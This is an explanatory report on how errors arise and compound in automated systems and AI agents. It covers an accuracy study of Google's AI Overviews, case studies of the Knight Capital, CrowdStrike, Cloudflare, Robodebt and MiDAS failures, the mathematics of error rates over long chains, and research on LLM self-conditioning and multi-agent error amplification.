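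The objection about the answer key is correct but probably doesn't change the result much. If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, Oumi could have marked as many as three correct overviews in every hundred as errors, and the true accuracy in February could have been as high as 94%. Google prefers a cleaned-up version of the test with about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3 points.

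Webb defends the use of AI graders on the grounds that people at Oumi checked a sample of the grading by hand and used the results to estimate the margin of error. On whether claims were supported, he mentions a sample of 25 accurate overviews in which HallOumi wrongly rejected very few or none of the supported claims. This is somewhat reassuring, but 25 overviews is a small sample from which to judge 1,609.

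The choice of questions matters most, and it could bias the result in either direction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one of its older models had answered wrongly, so they are harder than average for a model working from memory. But an AI Overview can look things up, and each SimpleQA question has one stable answer that someone has already found on the web. Real searches about symptoms, prices or the latest news often have no such answer. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point about the questions was "somewhat valid", and added that outside tests were essential because companies have an interest in the result.

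Google could settle much of this by publishing accuracy figures for real searches. It has published a test in which Gemini 3 gave wrong information 28% of the time, but the model was working without the search engine, and Google says the overviews are more accurate. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, complained to Ortiz that Google had disputed the study without releasing independently verified figures.

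The study also had no comparison group. As The Decoder notes, Oumi did not test how often people would find the right answer from ordinary search results, and websites contain mistakes too. With an error rate of 9%, the overviews would reduce errors if people who read the links themselves got 12% of the same questions wrong, but would more than double them if those people got only 4% wrong. A fair test would give the same questions to two groups of people, one with overviews and one without, and count the wrong answers in each.

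Such a test would also have to record whether people check the sources. According to a Pew Research Center survey that Chandler cites, Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. The two sets of visits probably involved different kinds of question, so the summary may not explain the whole gap. If people rarely open the sources, few will notice that the Wikipedia page linked under the Marley answer gives two different years. A reader who does notice may have trouble showing the problem to anyone else, because Google can generate a different overview for the same search a few seconds later.

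## How did single faults cause large losses in trading, software and public benefits?

The total harm from wrong search answers is hard to estimate because Google holds most of the figures. Some failures in other fields are better documented because a regulator, a court or the company itself investigated and published the findings. Faults at the broker Knight Capital and the software companies CrowdStrike and Cloudflare did most of their damage within hours or days. Two government systems, Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan, produced false claims against benefit recipients for years.

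### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a technician missed one server during an update. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

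Knight's SMARS program filled each customer order, the "parent", by sending smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold all the shares. SMARS still contained code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

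This did no harm for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. The new code reused a flag (a yes/no setting on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to replace the old code on all eight servers, but a technician copied the new code to only seven.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. The server processed 212 customer orders and kept sending child orders for each. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 per customer order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to SMARS.

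Between 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who understood one would have had up to 89 minutes to fix the server before trading began.

Senior staff noticed the problem almost at once, because a large position was building up in an internal account with a limit of $2 million. If the unwanted positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed that limit in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

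Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, so the old code ran there too. Google had ended its 2009 malware warnings by restoring the previous version of a file, but at Knight the previous version contained the fault.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost the $460 million on these positions. Its trading also moved the price of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some other investors paid too much or received too little. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

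The SEC thought that a second technician checking the servers could have prevented the incident. A program that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it could have caught the fault even after the technician's mistake. Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, but the exchange's programme began only on 1 August, so the new code probably handled no relevant orders before then.

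Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders too.

### CrowdStrike: the twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash stops the entire machine. CrowdStrike updates Falcon partly through small configuration files that describe new attack patterns, so it can respond to them without changing the program itself.

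In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon with a new kind of pattern. The definition of this pattern had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says nobody noticed because the 21st field held a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, in every test, so the program never needed the missing value. The new pattern passed 12 automated test cases and a stress test. The first few live updates also had a wildcard in that field, and they "performed as expected", according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

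CrowdStrike released the next update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Unlike the earlier ones, this update contained a pattern that required a particular value in the 21st field. The file passed a check by a program called the Content Validator, because the validator was also built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

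The company had no staged release for these files, so one mistake brought down millions of Windows devices around the world, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. In this case, no one had ignored an email, and the evidence available beforehand was reassuring. Five months of successful tests and updates had shown that the software worked with a wildcard, but they had not covered the case that failed.

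The mismatch went undiscovered for about five months, but the crashes made it obvious once the bad file arrived. Recovery took much longer than noticing the crashes, because Falcon's driver loads early when Windows starts, so a restarted machine could crash again before receiving a corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of Windows sensors online (copies of Falcon on customers' machines) was more than 97% of its level before the update on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so they make the repair look faster than it was.

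The missing checks were simple. On the day of the crash, CrowdStrike wrote a patch to count the fields when it builds the software. Six days later it added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It also introduced staged release for the configuration files. Any one of these could have prevented most of the damage, and counting the fields would have revealed the mismatch in February.

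### Cloudflare: a file that was too large

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, so a fault in it can take many unrelated sites offline at once. This happened on 18 November 2025, and Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

The fault began with a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. One of Cloudflare's products uses a list of characteristics, called features, to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. A database query rebuilds the file containing this list every five minutes. The query looked up a table's columns without specifying the database. Once the new permissions made a second database visible, the query returned duplicates, and the file doubled in size.

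The software that read the file had a limit of 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. Cloudflare says the bad file had more than 200 features but doesn't explain how doubling about 60 could produce that many. When the file exceeded the limit, the newer version of the software crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots could turn away real people.

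Cloudflare sent each new file to its whole network within minutes because bot operators change their methods quickly, but the system could spread a bad file just as fast.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors in Cloudflare's timeline, and engineers started investigating a minute later. They had trouble finding the cause because the network kept recovering and failing again. The permissions change was reaching the database cluster gradually, so the file, rebuilt every five minutes, could come out good or bad depending on which part of the cluster ran the query.

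The engineers suspected an attack, which seemed more likely because Cloudflare's public status page, which another company hosts, happened to fail at the same time. They weren't confident that the features file was responsible until 13:37. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 an earlier version had restored most traffic. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019 but gave no estimate of the financial loss. Most customers also couldn't log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings, because the login page depended on another service that had failed.

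Cloudflare did not check the file's size and contents before distributing it, apparently because it trusted a file that its own systems had produced. Afterwards it promised to check such files as strictly as it checks data from users, and to add more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network.

### Robodebt: a year's income in equal slices

Australia's Robodebt scheme worked much more slowly and did far more harm to individuals. It compared the income that benefit recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the employment period. But by law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight.

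A simplified example shows how this creates a debt. Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and a recipient can earn $100 a fortnight before the benefit falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims nothing. She then loses her job and receives the full benefit for the 13 fortnights from January to June, a total of $6,500. She has declared her income correctly and owes nothing.

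Her employer reports earnings of $26,000 for the financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June. That averages $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. An income of $1,000 would have reduced her benefit by $450, half of the $900 above the threshold, leaving $50. The software calculates that the government overpaid her by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. With the scheme's 10% penalty, the bill is $6,435, almost everything she received while out of work.

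Averaging would have given the right result if she had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year. Many benefit recipients, particularly casual workers and students, have earnings that vary. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation that the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from that inquiry, a royal commission. Before Robodebt, government staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for more detailed pay records. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 cases from three financial years, which would have taken staff 43 years at the old rate. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal.

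The software raised a debt if a recipient did not reply to the letter. Some people never received the letter because they had moved. Others logged on and confirmed the employer's figure, which was correct for the year as a whole, without knowing that the software would then average it. Recipients who disagreed had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

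The government had clear warnings before the scheme started. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that averaging might not be lawful. Ministers were told in a February 2015 briefing that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal sent to Cabinet a few weeks later left out averaging and said no legislation was necessary. In that year's pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to decide most cases. The scheme had drawn strong public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator.

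The lawyers had identified the problem before the first letter went out, but almost five years passed before it was corrected. Time to detection is therefore a poor measure of this failure.

The Federal Court of Australia found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The first class action settlement was for A$112 million. Beach (2026) set that settlement aside in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* after new evidence from the royal commission, and approved a new one. The new settlement adds A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025).

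The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it may include about A$1 billion that the government claimed but never collected. The newspaper also reported that some people went without food or took their own lives, harms that no cost estimate can measure.

The new procedure dropped a check from the old one, which was to ask the employer what the person had earned in each fortnight. Cabinet also never received the lawyers' warning, and the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that future proposals include any such legal advice.

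### MiDAS: averaging as evidence of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used averages in a similar way, but to accuse people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, could decide fraud cases without staff. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 every week, and so to have hidden wages while claiming.

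MiDAS applied its rules to new claims and to old ones, some from as far back as 2007, Government Technology reported. Appeals could have warned the agency that something was wrong. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time. The poor notices therefore harmed the accused and hid the size of the problem from the agency.

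The agency stopped the fully automated decisions after 22 months and had finished reviewing them two years later. The best-known result, an error rate of 93%, comes from the first review in 2016, which included only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for everyone who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

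| Review | Cases covered | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | 22,427 that the computer decided alone | 93% |
| Final review, 2017 | 40,195 that the computer decided alone | 85% |
| Final review, 2017 | 22,589 that the computer started and passed to an investigator | 44% |
| Final review, 2017, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

If the 40,195 cases include the first 22,427, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining automated findings, a lower rate than in the first group. The final review left out 4,955 cases that people had already settled on appeal.

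A reversal doesn't necessarily mean that the agency owed the person money. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received too much but had not intended to commit fraud. Averaging mattered more among early reversals in cases with some staff involvement. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 72% of these 6,872 reversals involved wages averaged over a quarter. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many didn't. The percentages therefore measure how many fraud findings the state couldn't support, and some people whose findings were reversed may still have broken the rules.

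Michigan refunded $20.8 million. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that some of the accused had also faced criminal charges, some of which the state had to drop. The process lacked a step to obtain weekly wages and look for evidence of intent before accusing anyone. Since August 2015, only trained staff have been allowed to make fraud decisions.

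Staff involvement does not guarantee accuracy, as the 44% figure shows. The investigators' cases were more reliable than the automated ones, but they may have been stronger to begin with. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, may explain some of the remaining errors.

### Present but unable to stop it

At Knight, senior staff lacked information and clear authority. The monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so staff tried to repair it while it was still trading. The IT staff at CrowdStrike's customers had little control over when the configuration files arrived. Cloudflare's engineers had the authority to restore the old file, but they lacked the right information for two hours. Once they knew the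 cause, they restored the file quickly.

Robodebt's compliance officers knew how to investigate a case properly, but the department told them to send people to the website and deliberately left their telephone number off the letters. The lawyers knew that averaging might be unlawful but could not stop the scheme themselves, and the ministers and senior officials with the power to stop it let it continue.

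The software behind Robodebt also had bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name didn't match. Fixing every bug would not have stopped it from averaging people's income, because the government had chosen that method. In the 2015 pilots, staff did the process by hand and still used the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. The royal commission called the removal of human intervention "a key factor", as Information Age reported, and automation made the scheme much larger, but the debts would still have been unlawful if people had applied the same rule.

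MiDAS combined a bad method, averaging, with a policy of letting a computer decide alone whether someone had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan describes the system as "designed to operate without human oversight". At Cloudflare, everyone agreed that the file was wrong and wanted the old one back. A faulty policy can last much longer because the people in charge may think the system is working.

| Case | Speed | Scale | Warnings | Reversibility |
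|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | 4 million trades; loss of more than $460 million | 97 unread emails before the market opened | Low: Knight took the loss on its unwanted positions |
| CrowdStrike | Crashes soon after the file arrived | Millions of Windows devices | None obvious; tests and earlier updates succeeded | High but slow: about 99% of sensors online after ten days |
| Cloudflare | About three hours for most traffic | Most of the network's core traffic | Automated test after three minutes, but misleading symptoms | High: the old file restored most traffic within minutes |
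| Robodebt | Almost five years | About 433,000 people; at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts | Legal advice before the start, then public criticism | Partial: compensation can't undo the distress or the deaths |
| MiDAS | 22 months | About 44,000 reversed fraud findings | Few fraud findings upheld on appeal, but poor notices limited appeals | Partial: $20.8 million in refunds, some of them years later |

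## How do small error rates add up over many steps?

At Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, a single fault did enormous damage. A long pipeline can also fail without a serious fault, because the small chance of error at each step adds up.

Suppose each step introduces an error with probability e, so it goes right with probability 1 − e. If the steps are independent, two steps both go right with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and a chain of n steps goes right from start to finish with probability

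success = (1 − e)^n

If each step has a 1% error rate, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, because 0.99 to the 100th power is about 0.37. Such a chain makes one error per run on average, but about 37% of runs have none, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more.

| Error rate per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
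| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A chain ten times as long needs about a tenth of the error rate per step to succeed equally often. For a 100-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step can have an error rate of at most about 0.105%.

It takes many tests to show that a step is that good. By the same formula, a step with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of producing no errors in 100 tests. It takes about 3,000 tests in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%.

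Short chains also produce many errors if they handle many items. If the website pipeline with 200,000 pages a day had ten steps, each with a 1% error rate, about 19,000 pages a day would contain at least one error.

### When steps differ and errors cluster

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that nothing corrects errors. Real pipelines break all of these assumptions, sometimes in ways that lower the overall error rate.

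Two chains with the same average error rate can have similar success rates but benefit very differently from a single repair. If each of 100 steps has an error rate of 1%, the chain succeeds 37% of the time. If 99 steps have an error rate of 0.5% and one has an error rate of 50.5%, the average is still 1%, and the chain succeeds 30% of the time. Reducing the bad step's error rate to 0.5% doubles the second chain's success rate to 61%, whereas making one step perfect in the first chain raises its rate only from 36.6% to 37.0%. A team that knows only its average error rate can't tell which chain it has.

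Errors also tend to cluster in difficult items. Suppose half the items in an accounts pipeline are clean printouts with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and the other half are crumpled receipts with an error rate of 1.9%. The average is again 1%, but 53% of the items are free of errors after 100 steps. After 200 steps, 42% are, compared with the 13% given by the simple formula. By step 100, 85% of the receipts have an error, compared with about 10% of the printouts.

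Some errors also don't affect the result, such as when an agent searches the wrong folder before it finds the right file. If only one error in ten affects the result, a 1% error rate per step is effectively 0.1%, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

### What correction changes

Many pipelines correct some of their own errors. A later step may compare an invoice with the original order, or an LLM agent may rewrite a program that fails to run. The recovery rate, r, is the chance per step that the pipeline corrects an existing error.

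With recovery, the work moves back and forth between two states, right and wrong. Let x be the share of runs that are in error at a given moment. At the next step, a fraction e of the correct runs go wrong, which is (1 − x) × e of the total, and a fraction r of the wrong runs come right, which is x × r. The share stops changing when these two flows are equal:

(1 − x) × e = x × r, so x = e / (e + r)

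If e is 1% and r is 20%, the long-run share in error is 1/21, or 4.8%. The share gets close to this level after about 20 steps and stays there. The chance of at least one error in 100 steps is still 63%, but each error lasts only five steps on average.

The choice between these two numbers depends on whether an error can cause harm before the pipeline corrects it. When an agent drafts a report, only the final version counts, so 4.8% is the right figure. If each step sends a payment or a letter, an error does harm immediately, and 63% is closer to the right figure.

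| Recovery rate per step | Share of runs in error at step 100, with e = 1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 2.0% |

The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the error rate e to the recovery rate r, so doubling r helps as much as halving e. Doubling r may be easier in a pipeline that corrects very few errors.

The model underestimates the share of wrong runs if errors become harder to correct as they age. *The Hallucination Snowball* found such a pattern, with more errors escaping at later hand-overs. As an extreme case, suppose the pipeline has a 20% chance of correcting an error at the next step and no chance after that. Then 80% of errors are permanent, and about 55% of runs are wrong after 100 steps. Someone who measured recovery only on fresh errors would have predicted 4.8%.

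A model can also notice an error and fail to correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that between 53% and 94% of revised answers were wrong in 14 test groups, which used older models or models with reasoning switched off. As a rough illustration, suppose a model notices half of its existing errors at each step. If 47% of its revisions are right, r is about 24%, and the work is in error 4% of the time. If 6% are right, r is 3%, and the work is in error 25% of the time. These error estimates may be too low, because a revision can also make a right answer wrong, which raises e.

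### Must language models fail exponentially?

The chain formula is central to a dispute about LLMs. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that if every token carries some chance of an error the model can't undo, the chance of a fully correct text shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer.

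Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates how quickly errors would compound. With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct text halves about every 70 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. At 0.1%, it halves about every 700 tokens. LLMs regularly write correct passages much longer than a paragraph, so either their rate of fatal errors is far below 1% per token or the exponential formula doesn't describe them.

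Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions, especially when a verifier checks the model's work. The type-checker of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, can reject an invalid step, and the system can then go back and try another. He proposes testing two models against real data, the exponential one and a two-state model with recovery like the one above, but reports no results in the post.

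The test would compare success rates at several lengths. Under the exponential model, a system that succeeds 80% of the time at some length succeeds 64% of the time at twice that length and 41% at four times. If the system recovers from errors, the curve levels off instead. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks also flattens the curve, so flattening alone is weak evidence of recovery. The mixture of clean printouts and crumpled receipts gave 53% success at 100 steps and 42% at 200 without any error correction, while an exponential curve that starts at 100% and passes through 53% at 100 steps would fall to 28% at 200. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to examine the runs and count the errors that the system made and then repaired.

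In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord expressed the exponential model as a half-life, measuring tasks by the time a person would need instead of the number of steps. If an AI agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of such work, its half-life determines its success rate on tasks of any length. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of 19 minutes or less, 90% on tasks of 9 minutes or less, and 99% on tasks of less than a minute.

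The tasks an agent completes 50% of the time are much longer than those it can do reliably in a pipeline. The exact ratios hold only if the failure rate is constant. If an agent's half-life varies between kinds of task, its overall success rate will fall more slowly as tasks get longer than a single half-life predicts.

LeCun's formula also has an optimistic reading. If each step is right with probability p, the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s is

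H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length. For a success rate of 50%, it is 69 steps when p is 99%, 138 when p is 99.5%, and 693 when p is 99.9%. On a test of single steps, a model that improves from 99% to 99.5% has gained half a percentage point. On long tasks it can go twice as far. Any fixed error rate still leads to failure eventually, but each halving of the rate doubles the length at which this happens.

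### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues stated the formula's assumptions and then tested whether they hold for real models. To separate planning (deciding what to do) from execution (carrying out the plan), they gave the model both the plan and all the knowledge the plan required. The model received a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn it received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

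The test covered models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The models had to give each total directly, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns, so its accuracy over those 15 turns must have averaged about 95.5% or less.

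The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on, even though a turn was not marked wrong just for starting from a wrong total. If a model had a total of 140 when the correct total was 150, and then correctly added 12 to get 152, that turn counted as correct.

Two explanations seemed possible. Models might do worse as their input grows longer, whatever it contains, or they might make more errors when the input includes their own earlier mistakes, which the paper calls self-conditioning. To tell these apart, the researchers rewrote each conversation's history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

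Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, though larger models lost less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the worse all of these models did, regardless of size. This may be because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

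Self-conditioning breaks the assumption of independence, but it doesn't shorten the error-free part of a run, because it starts only after the first mistake. If a model's error rate is 1% until its first error and 5% afterward, it still has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. The increase matters in pipelines that can correct or tolerate errors. With a recovery rate of 20%, a constant 5% error rate would leave the work in error 20% of the time, compared with 4.8% at a 1% error rate.

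### What reasoning improves

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did much better. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when their earlier answers were all wrong as when they were all correct. The researchers found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to those earlier answers. They also suggest that training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing the task, may weaken its tendency to continue existing patterns.

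Deleting the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason, and a pipeline's designer can do this without changing the model. Asking the models to check their own answers helped less and didn't remove the problem.

Reasoning also let models carry out more steps in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model they tested got beyond six words, and DeepSeek-V3 failed at four. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of that model, managed more than 100. The table shows the results for four other reasoning models, with the error rate per step that the exponential formula implies.

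| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four models date from 2025 and have successors, so the ranking is out of date. The large gaps between the models are of more lasting interest. A short test would hardly have shown them, since the implied rates would give every model in the table an accuracy of at least 98% on a list of ten words.

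The implied rates shouldn't be applied to other kinds of work. A model can add a list of numbers in any order, for instance by splitting it into groups, so this test is easier than a chain in which every step depends on the last. In real tasks, the steps also vary in difficulty, and there may be several good plans. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that their measure of a whole run counts one mistake as failure even if the model later corrects it. They also found self-conditioning in three agent tests that were more realistic, including one based on online shopping.

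An ordinary program can add two-digit numbers without errors, so there is no need to use an LLM for it. Handing such steps to a program is one of the surest ways to reduce the number of steps the model has to get right. But the model still has to call the right program with the right inputs each time, and some steps involve judgments that are hard to write as code.

### A factor of 17.2 from three agents

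Errors can also add up across agents that work side by side. If three agents each research part of a report, an error by any of them can end up in the final text. The error amplification factors of 17.2 and 4.4 come from a study of such groups, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which has since appeared in a journal. The researchers compared a single agent with four ways of organising a group, keeping the instructions, tools and computing budget the same. They tested 260 configurations, which combined these five arrangements with models from three companies and six sets of tasks.

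In an independent group, the agents don't communicate, and the system combines their results at the end. In a centralised group, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised group, the agents discuss the task with each other. A hybrid group has both a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

In January 2026, a post on Google's research blog by Kim and colleagues described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake "propagates to the final result". The factor of 17.2 for independent groups cannot mean that they gave 17.2 times as many wrong answers as a single agent. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%.

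The team estimated the factor by analysing the tokens in the agents' traces. If an agent gets a price wrong and repeats it in ten later lines of its reasoning, the mistake can take up much of the trace, but it can spoil the final answer only once, and not at all if a coordinator notices and discards it. The success rates lead to a very different conclusion from the traces.

| Arrangement | Amplification in the traces | Tasks completed | Failures compared with a single agent |
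|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Independent groups failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and the other groups failed about as often as a single agent. The study also found that the rate of factual errors was 4.6% higher in independent groups than for a single agent, and 22.7% lower, on average, in groups whose members or coordinator checked the work. A centralised group had a trace factor of 4.4 even though its coordinator's checks reduced factual errors.

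If each of n agents makes an error with probability e, the chance of at least one error is at most n × e, because the chance that any of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. If the errors are independent, the chance is 1 − (1 − e)^n, which is less than n × e when there is more than one agent. For example, three agents with independent errors and a 1% error rate each have a 2.97% chance of at least one error. Even if every error spoils the result, three agents fail at most three times as often as one.

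The independent groups in the main experiment had three agents each. Raising the failure rate by a factor of 17.2 would take at least 18 agents, and then only if each agent rarely failed. This limit assumes that each agent is as reliable as a single agent working alone and that combining the results adds no errors. Splitting a fixed budget among several agents can break the first assumption, because each agent gets a smaller share of it.

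This seems to have happened on PlanCraft, a set of tasks in which agents make objects in the game Minecraft. Each step changes the materials available for the next, so there is little work that several agents can divide between them. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made it. A centralised group had one agent research the recipe and another check the materials, although neither job needed a separate agent. Independent groups completed 17% of these tasks, compared with 57% for a single agent. On financial questions, where agents could look into revenue, costs and competitors at the same time, every kind of group did better than a single agent. Centralised groups completed 63%, compared with 35% for a single agent.

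Checking also introduced coordination failures, such as misread messages or two agents disagreeing about who should do what. The rate of these failures was 1.8% in centralised groups and 12.4% in hybrid ones. Independent groups had none, since their agents had nothing to coordinate.

### What the statistics support

The researchers also used a regression, which estimates how much each factor affects success while accounting for the others. Its result for error amplification changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, with 180 configurations, amplification appeared to do more damage when agents had more tools to choose from. The p-value was 0.007, meaning that if there were no real effect, a result at least this strong would occur by chance less than once in a hundred. When the team added two sets of software tasks, bringing the total to 260 configurations, the estimate changed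 direction and the p-value rose to 0.33. Amplification by itself had no detectable effect either, with a p-value of 0.66.

In the journal version, Kim and colleagues make a narrower claim, that amplification lowers success more on tasks that a single agent already does well. They call this "baseline-scaled error amplification". It is plausible, since a group has little to lose on tasks where a single agent nearly always fails. It is also compatible with the lack of an overall effect, because an effect can be large on some tasks and absent on others. The p-value is 0.030 after adjusting for similarity among results from the same set of tasks.

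This result deserves little weight for two reasons. The regression tested 19 effects, so about one would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. When the team corrected for this in a separate calculation, three effects remained, none of which involved amplification. The regression also used the same five amplification factors, one for each arrangement, on every set of tasks. Independent groups differ from centralised ones in many other ways, including how much they communicate and how many steps they take, and five values are too few to reliably separate the effect of amplification from the effects of these other differences.

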